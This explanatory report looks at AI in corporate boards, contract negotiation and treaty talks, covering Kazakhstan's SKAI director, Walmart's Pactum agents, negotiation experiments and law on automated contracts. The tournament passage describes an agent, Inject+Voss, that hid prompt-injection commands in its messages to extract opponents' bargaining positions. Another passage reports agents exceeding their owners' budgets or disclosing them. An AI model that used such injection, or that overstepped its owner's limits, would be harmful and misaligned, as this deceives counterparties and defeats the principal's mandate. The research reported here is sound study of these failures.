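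Liability also differs when a decision binds other people. Some traders got worse prices because of Knight, but most of the loss fell on the firm that had chosen the software. Shareholders who elect a company's directors bear much of the loss from a bad merger, and directors owe them legal duties. A bad statute harms citizens who may have opposed it, and legislators risk only their seats. Trading also needs no veto players, because buyers can ignore a price they dislike, while taxpayers must pay a tax even if they oppose it.

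These differences rule out making laws at machine speed more clearly than administering them at machine speed. Many of the millions of payments in a government budget are as small, standard and correctable as a trade. An agency could let software approve refunds up to a fixed amount, halt it automatically if total refunds or the error rate passed a threshold, and compensate anyone it wronged. Parliaments already do something similar when they link pensions to inflation. They debate the formula at length and settle it once, and the payments then change every year without another vote.

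Governments could extend this more easily to events they can foresee. Legislators can write a formula for rising prices because they know that prices will rise, but a formula for a pandemic or a war would be much harder to write. An AI agent could adapt to such events where a formula cannot, but legislators would be agreeing to the agent's judgement without knowing in advance what it would decide.

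## An AI with a vote on a company board

A company's board sets the limits for the company's automated systems and decides matters too large or unusual for a preset limit, such as buying a competitor or replacing the chief executive. In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan gave an AI system, SKAI, a voting seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's shares in the national railway, the power grid and many other businesses. The fund managed about $88 billion of assets at the end of 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*.

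### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

SKAI uses a Kazakh language model to analyse the fund's rules, its other documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). The law reserves major decisions to the board SKAI joined, including borrowing an amount equal to 1 per cent or more of the fund's equity, buying or selling 10 per cent or more of another company, and moving a quarter or more of the fund's assets into another business, according to Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025). In 2025 the board considered 79 matters, including the next year's budget and a five-year plan, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

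Decisions need a simple majority, so one vote matters only when the other directors are almost evenly split. SKAI joined on 26 September, the day after an assistant to the president left the board, which then had six human members. A seventh joined on 20 December but missed the three remaining meetings. For the rest of the year, SKAI could therefore have broken a three-to-three tie, unless the chairman had a casting vote. Such a tie is unlikely on a board that the prime minister chairs and the government elects.

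SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. The fund publishes attendance, but no record of how SKAI voted seems to be public. At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI supplied figures that an analyst could also have produced. They showed that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75 per cent to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The same account gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the year before, which is almost certainly wrong, and it is unclear whether the mistake came from SKAI or the press office.

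The legal basis for the appointment is weak. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings, to be directors. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special law on the fund lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, replies that this provision covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible, and that the general law applies where the special law has no rule. His reading seems the better one.

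Ospanov asks whether someone could challenge the decisions that SKAI takes part in, though he does not dispute the appointment itself. If a decision broke the rules, a director who missed the meeting or voted against it may challenge it in court, and so may a shareholder whose interests it harmed. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so the risk looks small. Ospanov still advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision.

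The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee voting, in which directors send in ballots without gathering. This raises a more practical problem. Somebody has to load SKAI's documents, configure it and presumably sign its ballots, but Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions. SKAI also has no legal personality, so no court can order it to pay damages, and the people on the board remain answerable for whatever it helps to pass.

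The fund announced SKAI as an independent member, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all of them people. Independent directors are supposed to check management without depending on it. SKAI uses documents that the fund's staff supply and runs on a computer that one of the fund's companies operates, so management controls much of the information it can use.

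On 11 November 2026 Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption offence. No court has convicted him, and the authorities have not disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any director could have noticed a problem. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's boards as ineffective when he introduced the new chief executive on 1 December, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). He also objected that the fund writes its own purchasing rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance. A director with direct access to the purchasing records, human or not, might find suspicious contracts sooner, but would not remove that conflict of interest.

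The fund presents SKAI mainly as a way to make better-informed decisions, and it has published no figures on time saved at board level. The board's 21 meetings were 17 days apart on average. If they had been evenly spaced, a proposal would have waited an average of about nine days for the next meeting, and having an AI member does not bring that meeting forward. SKAI could save time on the papers, but most of the directors still have to read them.

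### Earlier AI systems in the boardroom

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong fund that invested in biotechnology, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*, write that VITAL assessed more than 50 risk factors and gained a vote on investments. Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director. The partners had agreed not to invest unless VITAL's analysis supported the deal, so it could block an investment but could not make them approve one faster.

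In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, avoided the legal problem by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer without a vote. G42 built the system, and G42's company Presight worked on the UAE's lawmaking plans. Aiden follows discussions live and offers data and suggestions, which the directors can ignore. Lloyds Banking Group has since begun a pilot to use AI in its board's work, the first such pilot among Britain's 100 largest listed companies.

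Researchers who brought AI into executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian company, found it most useful for interrupting habitual thinking and slowing discussion enough for people to reflect. A slower meeting can still shorten the whole decision. A few hours of awkward questions at the start might have saved one of Eisenhardt's slow firms much of the nine months it lost on a single option.

This only works if executives challenge the system's advice. Bana and Julka cite a survey in which about 74 per cent of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than from colleagues or friends. SAP, which sells business software, ran the survey, so the figure deserves some caution, but executives with that much confidence in AI would be prone to automation bias.

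### What company law lets a board hand over

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law requires every director to be a natural person, so SKAI could not hold a seat on their boards. The board must manage the company or direct the people who do, and it may delegate work to officers and committees. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or carefully chosen experts, but it describes such an expert as a "person". A director who relies directly on a language model's answer may therefore lack this protection, while one who relies on a finance chief's report written with the same model probably has it.

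A board may delegate authority, but it may not abdicate its duty to direct the company. The leading case on the difference is *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). A shareholder of DSC Communications objected to the contract of its chief executive, James Donald, who could leave with a very large payment if he decided in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably in how he ran the company. The shareholder argued that the size of the payment meant the directors had given up their power. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because many sound business decisions limit what directors can do later, and this board could still overrule Donald and make the payment.

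By the same reasoning, a Delaware board could let software set prices or approve small loans as long as the board could change the rules or switch the software off. A contract that bound the company to merge with whichever partner a model chose would probably count as abdication. The question is harder when a board can intervene but has nobody who understands the system well enough to do so. Knight Capital's staff were in a similar position, since they could have disconnected the router but did not understand its behaviour.

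Delaware judges presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Under this business judgment rule, a court considers whether a decision was wise only if a shareholder first overturns the presumption. Britain and Germany reach roughly similar results in different ways.

| | Delaware | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
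| Who can be a director | Only natural persons | At least one director must be a natural person | Only natural persons with full legal capacity |
| Protection for business decisions | Courts presume that directors were informed and honest | No formal rule, but judges rarely second-guess honest commercial judgement | Statute protects directors who reasonably thought they were well informed and acting for the company |
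| Who has to prove the case | The shareholder | Whoever sues | The director |
| Supervision | Directors are liable if they fail to oversee in bad faith | Directors who delegate must still supervise | Management must set up a system to detect threats to the company's survival |

After one trader's hidden losses caused the bank Barings to collapse in 1995, British courts made clear that its senior managers had been entitled to delegate work but still had a duty to supervise it. The German rule on proof might make directors there more cautious about relying on a model, because they would have to show that its output gave them a reasonable basis for deciding.

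### How courts treat a hurried decision

On Saturday 20 September 1980 the directors of Trans Union, an American company that leased railway cars, met at short notice and agreed in about two hours to sell the company. The financier Jay Pritzker had offered $55 a share, or about $690 million, when the shares had been trading at around $38. Trans Union's chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested that price to Pritzker, and he explained the deal to the board in 20 minutes. The directors had no written summary and no study of what the company was worth. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening at a party for the opening of Chicago's opera season, before he or any other director had read it.

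In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held 3–2 that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting. They lost the protection of the business judgment rule because they had not informed themselves, and the case later settled for $23.5 million. The majority objected to the short meeting because the directors had no advance notice of its subject and faced no emergency. The dissenters thought that experienced directors who already knew the company could judge such an offer in an afternoon. Eisenhardt gave much the same explanation for the fast decisions at some of the firms she studied.

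Delaware sets no minimum time for a board decision. Directors can approve a merger without meeting if they all consent in writing, although shareholders must then have at least 20 days' notice before they vote on it. Hasty decisions also became less risky for directors in 1986, when the state let companies excuse them from paying damages for carelessness. Many companies did so. If a board rushes a deal today, a court is more likely to delay the deal than to make the directors pay damages.

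A language model could have filled most of the gaps in the Trans Union board's file that Saturday. Within minutes, it could have valued the company by several methods, summarised the merger agreement and listed possible rival bidders. The directors might well have made a better decision with this material, but a judge reading the file afterwards would have found it much harder to tell whether they had thought about any of it.

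### Whether deference survives when software shapes the judgement

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that judges defer to directors' decisions, even bad ones, because the directors made those decisions themselves. That reason becomes weaker if a system the directors do not understand chooses which options they see and how risky each one looks. Montagnani and Passador think deference is still justified where AI supports human judgement, but where AI replaces it, the business judgment rule would protect directors who had abdicated their responsibility.

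Montagnani and Passador's main example is the European Union's AI Act. It requires documentation, risk assessment and human oversight from companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring or granting credit, though it does not regulate boards. They worry that firms will learn to produce records of supervision without anyone really supervising. A board could approve an acquisition in ten minutes and still have 300 pages of records indicating that it had considered everything.

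Directors have long relied on valuations by investment banks that they could not have reproduced, and courts have accepted this. Bana and Julka report that some legal scholars therefore want to treat AI output like an outside expert's advice. A director can question a model for longer than most bankers would tolerate, but the comparison holds only partly, because a model has no reputation to lose and a client cannot sue it.

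A court needs some way to tell whether an AI system supports the directors' judgment or replaces it. It could ask the directors which of the system's recommendations they rejected or changed, and why. This question resembles Justice Sohlberg's test for the Knesset. The answers would be evidence but not proof, since a board that always agreed with its system might just have a good system.

A related problem concerns directors' duty of oversight, which Delaware courts call the Caremark duty after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Directors are liable if they never tried to set up a system to report serious risks, or if they had one and consciously ignored what it turned up. Either failure must be in bad faith. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI leaves this standard unchanged but changes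 the evidence. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never raised, but they can ignore signs that the software is failing, such as fewer alerts while complaints from employees or regulators increase.

No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about AI risks by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Nobody yet knows how judges will apply the Caremark standard to such claims.

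### A chief executive's chatbot sessions as evidence

Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) describes a chief executive who consulted ChatGPT about his strategy in a dispute with the leaders of a subsidiary. The company dismissed them and gave several reasons over time. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, treated the ChatGPT sessions as evidence that those reasons were a pretext, and that the company wanted to remove the executives and take control of the subsidiary for financial gain.

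The case appears to be *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio met revenue targets. In July 2025 it dismissed the studio's three leaders while they were preparing a game that might have triggered the extra payment.

The chatbot decided nothing, and the chief executive remained fully responsible. It may have saved him time, because a chatbot answers at once, while an executive who takes such a plan to the company's lawyers has to wait for an appointment and may hear that it is a bad idea. But a discussion with the lawyers usually stays confidential, whereas a court may well order the company to hand over a chatbot transcript.

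Transcripts could also help honest directors. A board that questioned a model closely about a merger and kept the transcript could show a judge what it had asked and doubted. Trans Union's directors had no comparable record. Shareholders who sue can often obtain such records, while people affected by federal regulations have struggled to learn whether an agency used AI at all. The records will become less useful if executives respond by avoiding written questions or asking only those that would look good in court.

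### Companies that software runs

In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the Oxford law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller consider what would happen if software replaced the people at the top of a company. They expect this to begin in "self-driving subsidiaries" with very narrow functions. Company law has mostly tried to stop managers from serving themselves at the shareholders' expense, and Armour and Eidenmüller expect AI to reduce such problems. The main danger would then be harm to outsiders, for example when a program told to maximise profit breaks the law because doing so is profitable. They think regulation would have to focus on the goals people give such companies and on who pays when the software fails.

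They also warn that governments might compete to attract these companies with loose rules. Kazakhstan appointed an AI director although its company law seems to forbid it, which suggests that a government keen to look modern may act before the legal questions are settled. Self-serving managers might also remain a problem, because whoever writes the goal and chooses the data can steer the software. SKAI's dependence on the fund's management shows how easily that could happen.

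Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that American law may already allow a company with no people in charge. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), which does not need a board. Its members, who own it, can set almost any management rules they like in a contract called an operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, a person sets up an LLC, writes an agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws. The company continues to exist and can own property and sign contracts, with nobody left to overrule the program.

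The last step is the doubtful one, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern reads some of these statutes as letting the operating agreement override that rule. He also suggests that two such companies could own each other, so that each would always have a member. Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that the statutes support this or that judges would accept it.

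A business that only wants quick decisions does not need the disputed step. A parent company can remain the only member of an LLC, let software run it day to day, and keep the power to replace the software. The people on the parent's board still have to supervise the LLC, and outsiders know whom to blame, though limited liability may leave them unpaid if the LLC has little money. This is close to Armour and Eidenmüller's self-driving subsidiary, and it seems possible under existing law.

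### Decisions that could already run at machine speed

Below board level, software already makes many decisions without human approval. Airlines use it to change ticket prices, card companies to block suspicious payments, and advertisers to bid for space on a web page while the page loads. These decisions have the features that make share trades easy to automate. Orders for routine supplies and the overnight placement of spare cash have them too, and companies could hand these decisions to software with little change to the law.

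Hiring and lending are harder to delegate. A program can assess an application in seconds, but a wrongly rejected applicant may never find out why. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. Firms that add human review to comply also bring back some of the delay.

Oil producers inject water into a field to push out more oil. At Samruk-Kazyna's companies, an AI system has cut the time needed to prepare decisions about this from 40 hours to two, according to the fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. The figure does not include the time engineers need to approve the plan or act on it. The fund also wants up to 70 per cent of decisions to be "taken with AI support" within two years. That could include any decision for which someone consulted an AI assistant, so reaching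 the target would be weak evidence of faster decisions.

Boards would have to rethink their limits before delegating more than this. Most companies require board approval for commitments above a certain size, on the assumption that officers can make only so many in a week. If an AI agent at Samruk-Kazyna took out 20 loans in a morning, each worth 0.9 per cent of the fund's equity, every loan would fall below the 1 per cent threshold, but together they would amount to 18 per cent. By law, increases in liabilities of 10 per cent or more must also go to the board, but that helps only if someone adds the loans together. An agent with such powers would need a daily limit on its total commitments and a program that stops it at that limit.

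## AI agents that negotiate contracts

Walmart has more suppliers than its buyers have time to bargain with, so in about 2021 it began using software from Pactum, a California company, to negotiate with some of the smaller ones. Walmart uses the software to buy goods for its own use, such as shopping carts and office supplies. Indisputably's *Walmart Is Using AI to Negotiate the Best Price With Some Vendors*, which quotes a Bloomberg report, explains that these contracts are often too small to justify much of a procurement manager's time.

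### How Walmart's software bargains

Pactum's analysts begin with a "value function", which describes how much each possible term is worth to the buyer, according to Chain Store Age. Suppose Walmart would be equally happy with a 1 per cent discount or 15 more days to pay. The chatbot can let a supplier choose between them, and a supplier with plenty of cash will probably choose to wait for its money. Fortune (2021) explains that the chatbot learns what each side values by offering such choices.

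Staff also set limits in advance, which together with the trade-offs form the software's mandate. If a supplier accepts terms within the limits, the software closes the deal and updates Walmart's records. It refers anything outside them to a person. The early chatbot chose mainly from prepared offers and messages. Software built on a language model can write its own and respond to unforeseen arguments, but it is harder to keep within its instructions.

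ProcureCon Supply Chain describes a three-month pilot in Canada in which Walmart tested AI negotiation software with 89 suppliers and five buyers. The pilot had a 64 per cent agreement rate, compared with Walmart's target of 20 per cent. ProcureCon calculates that rate from 100 invitations, but if it refers to the 89 suppliers, 57 of them agreed. Walmart then extended the software to more than 2,000 suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa. Packative, a vendor's blog, reports a 68 per cent agreement rate, savings of about 3 per cent and an average of 11 days per deal. Both accounts rely on a 2022 article in Harvard Business Review.

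*Negotiating with a robot*, an article from the Dutch research institute CWI, reports that earlier talks over such goods took weeks or months. It also reports that the software works out an acceptable price in milliseconds, so it presumably spent most of the 11 days waiting for a supplier to reply. Walmart had removed the delay on its own side. Many of the suppliers had never had a negotiation before because no buyer had time for one, so they gained the chance to negotiate.

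About three-quarters of the suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Their preference may be due as much to how little attention Walmart's buyers used to give them as to how well the chatbot bargained.

### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Negotiating software has since become fairly common among large companies. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the phone company Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale to agree binding terms. Bloomberg Government's *Pactum Lands $20 Million in Maersk-Backed Funding* (2024) reports that Maersk has used Pactum since 2021 for spot trucking, which means hiring trucks as needed rather than under a long contract.

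In June 2025 Pactum reported that its largest deal was worth $140.5 million and that its agents had negotiated and signed its fastest in 87 seconds. It now says it has more than 50 large companies as customers and that $55 billion of spending runs through its software. A competitor, Vertice (2026), launched an agent that negotiates software purchases. By launch, the agent had handled $500 million in more than 4,000 negotiations, an average of at most about $125,000 each.

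Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the software, and they leave out how many talks failed. Even so, the $140.5 million deal suggests that a contract's size matters less for delegation than how standard it is. A huge order for something with a market price may be easier to delegate than a small contract with unusual terms. An otherwise enthusiastic Procurement Magazine (2026) article about Pactum says that major contracts and strategic suppliers still need human judgement.

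Some of the largest reported time savings don't involve bargaining. Pactum (2026) advertises a 90 per cent shorter cycle for purchase requests, in which employees ask their company to buy something. That cycle consists of work and waiting inside one firm, where nobody gains by holding out for better terms.

### A tournament of negotiating agents

Companies rarely publish their failures, so the best evidence on how AI agents go wrong in bargaining comes from experiments. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. The agents negotiated with one another over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The first version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, covers about 120,000 negotiations,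 and the version in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, where the project began.

Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall, but the deals they reached had slightly worse terms than those of colder agents. Dominant agents got better terms but did not reach more deals. A company with thousands of small suppliers would probably want warm agents, since its main problem is that most negotiations never end in a contract.

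Inject+Voss claimed more for itself than any other agent in the tournament by manipulating its opponents. It used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then proposed anything worse than the position it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to corporations. The opposing agents rated their dealings with Inject+Voss among the worst in the tournament, so it did not win the overall prize.

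The overall winner planned each negotiation by working through its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities. It also had safeguards against opponents who tried to extract that plan, and it reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. Newer models probably resist prompt injection better than GPT-4o-mini did. A company can also keep its true limit out of the agent's instructions, so the agent cannot reveal it, and have a separate program check each offer.

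### Breached budgets and stronger opponents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations between agents that run on different models. They gave nine models real products to trade, including phones, cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget it was not supposed to exceed. Each pair could bargain for up to 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated each sale with five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost.

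| Model | Buyer went over budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and whose agent agreed to pay $900. The budget was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. A payment system that refused anything over $500 would have stopped the purchase, much as a limit built into Knight Capital's router would have stopped its trades. Budget breaches like this are therefore the easiest failure to prevent.

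Buyers could also lose money without breaking any rule. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price. Agents with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the loosest budget than with the tightest. An owner might do better by giving the agent a limit below the true one, but the agent would then miss some worthwhile deals.

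To measure the cost of using a weaker model, the researchers compared sales that every pairing had completed. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2 per cent more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1, while sellers with weaker agents earned 7 to 14 per cent less. These models are now old, and today's agents would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the gap between strong and weak agents may not have closed.

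### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded people's own belongings. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded for a week on the company's messaging system without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

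Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with one paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent, to the same buyer.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A company that buys a weak negotiating agent might be satisfied with it for years unless it compares its prices with another company's.

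Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and once the researchers allowed for this, the instructions had no significant effect on prices. Anthropic's participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they had little reason to deceive one another or hold out. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, a mistake that a longer interview might have prevented.

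### When a machine-made contract binds

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, settles whether a contract exists when AI models transact on people's behalf. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the state's version of the rule, provides that electronic agents can form a contract between themselves "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The intention that contract law requires comes from a person's decision to program and use the machine. Anthropic's statement that legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong, at least on whether a contract exists.

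The Act also lets a person who types 100 instead of 10 when ordering from a company's software cancel the order if the software gave no chance to correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. If the software itself makes the mistake, its owner has no such right and must rely on the contract or the ordinary law of mistake.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, and that December the General Assembly recommended it to all states (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has force only where a country enacts it. Under the model law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as the acts of the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected.

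An optional article softens this. The other side may not rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under this rule, the buyer of the $900 iPhone would probably have to pay, because $900 is an ordinary price for a $1,000 phone. The buyer's case would be stronger if the agent had told the seller about the $500 budget. A supplier whose hidden commands made an agent accept a doubled price could hardly claim it thought its customer expected this.

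The model law covers only whose contract it is, not whether a buyer who has lost money can recover it from the company that built the agent. Critics of agents that trade shares worry about the same gap.

### What the software made faster

Software now makes offers almost instantly, bargains with thousands of suppliers at once and records the results, but staff still have to set the mandate. Pactum advertises a first round of about 150 negotiations that can start within two to four weeks. Four weeks is about 160 working hours, or roughly an hour of preparation per negotiation. A company with a single contract would need the same preparation for one deal, so delegation saves the most time when one mandate covers many similar contracts.

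People also still have to handle the exceptions. If 68 per cent of 2,000 suppliers agree, 640 do not. At two hours each, these would take one buyer 1,280 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. Walmart can leave many of those contracts as they were, but a company that has to renew every contract cannot.

Trust takes time to build, however fast agents exchange messages. A factory, for example, has to wait for several deliveries to learn whether a new supplier is reliable. The tournament tested only single encounters, so it could not show whether companies would keep dealing with an agent like Inject+Voss.

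### Waiting as a tactic

Faster offers help little when one side delays on purpose. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed how the cost of delay affects a bargain in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each round of delay makes the gain worth less to them. Let a be the fraction of its value that the gain keeps for the first proposer after one round, and b the fraction it keeps for the other side. If both know these numbers, the first proposer's share is

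(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

and the other side accepts at once, because holding out would not get it more.

Suppose a buyer and a supplier are dividing a gain of $100,000 and make one offer a week. A week's delay costs the buyer 1 per cent of the value and the supplier, who is short of cash, 5 per cent. If the buyer proposes first, it gets 0.05 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or 84 per cent. If AI agents instead make an offer every minute, each round costs both sides far less, but in the same proportion, so the buyer still gets about $84,000. The split depends on how much each day of delay costs the two sides, and the agents have not changed that.

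In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the two sides agree immediately because each knows how patient the other is. Real companies do not know this, and a supplier that needs cash has reason to pretend it can wait. Telling the buyer that it can wait until spring proves nothing, since any supplier could say so. Going without the order until spring is convincing because the lost sales are expensive. AI agents can exchange messages faster, but they cannot shorten the three months of lost sales that make the supplier's claim convincing.

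Delay can have other advantages. A software buyer may hold off until the last week of the quarter, when the seller's staff need to meet their sales targets. In laboratory experiments, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) found that many pairs of bargainers settled only in the last seconds before a deadline. Agents that bargain quickly could make much shorter deadlines practical. Two companies that both want a quick deal could agree on a one-hour deadline, but a company that gains by waiting would refuse.

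Both companies could also give their true limits to a neutral program, which would tell them within seconds whether a deal is possible and set a price in between. But each side would have a reason to misstate its limit and so move the price. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two sides' possible limits overlap, so that neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no such procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Some worthwhile deals would fail, though perhaps fewer than fail now.

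None of the three experiments tested patience, because a deal was worth as much after many rounds as after one. The tournament did, however, also score agents on how few turns they needed. Some of the weaker buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study kept asking for discounts until the 30 rounds ran out, long after the seller had named its lowest price. They did so because they failed to recognise that they should accept or leave, not out of patience.

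No published figures show how much of the time spent on commercial negotiations is due to slow communication and how much to deliberate waiting. Walmart's results suggest that for small, routine contracts, most of the time goes to slow communication and queues. A shopping cart maker with several competitors gains little by holding out, because Walmart can buy elsewhere. Deliberate waiting probably accounts for much more of the time in negotiations over a large contract with a supplier that is hard to replace, or over the price of a merger.

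Delegation could make some of these talks harder. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who has no power to concede can sometimes force the other side to. A company could do this by giving its agent a tight limit and telling the supplier about it. If the supplier does the same, the two agents will reach an impasse within seconds, and the contract will go to people who still have time to wait.

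## AI in negotiations between states

A contract can bind two companies as soon as their AI agents agree on it. A treaty takes longer, because each government also has to satisfy its own ministries and parliament, and often dozens of other governments. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to begin developing rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. They gave experts two years to produce a text and left open whether it would be legally binding.

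### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The experts met on only 106 days in those 13 years, or about eight a year. *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, a chronology by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 62 days of meetings from 2017 to 2023. Three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016 add 14 days, and the sessions of 2024 to 2026 add 30. The experts had no common draft for the first 81 days. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed one in the second session of 2024, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference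 of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting in September 2026.

A lack of draft text did not hold up the negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. Fourteen governments had submitted a complete protocol of their own in May 2023. The experts' shared draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was about 1,200 words long by December 2025, and a language model could write that much in under a minute.

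The experts argued over single words. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the rules to cover only "lethal" weapons, while most states feared that this would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, but others thought the word "identify" would exclude too much. In both disputes, governments were disagreeing about which of their weapons the rules would restrict. The Red Cross suggested a way to resolve the dispute over "lethal", and the draft now says that a weapon is not exempt merely because someone can use it without killing anyone.

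The dispute over wording intensified as decisions approached. On the last day of the September 2026 session, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the experts' report and removed a provision requiring people to review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation.

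In November, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The most detailed account of the last night of the talks is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), though its publisher campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the other two words had been removed.

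Faster drafting would have saved almost none of the 13 years. Some of the delay came from waiting between meetings. The two expert sessions of 2026 were almost six months apart, so a proposal that failed in March had to wait until the end of August. Longer meetings might not have helped either. The member countries' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

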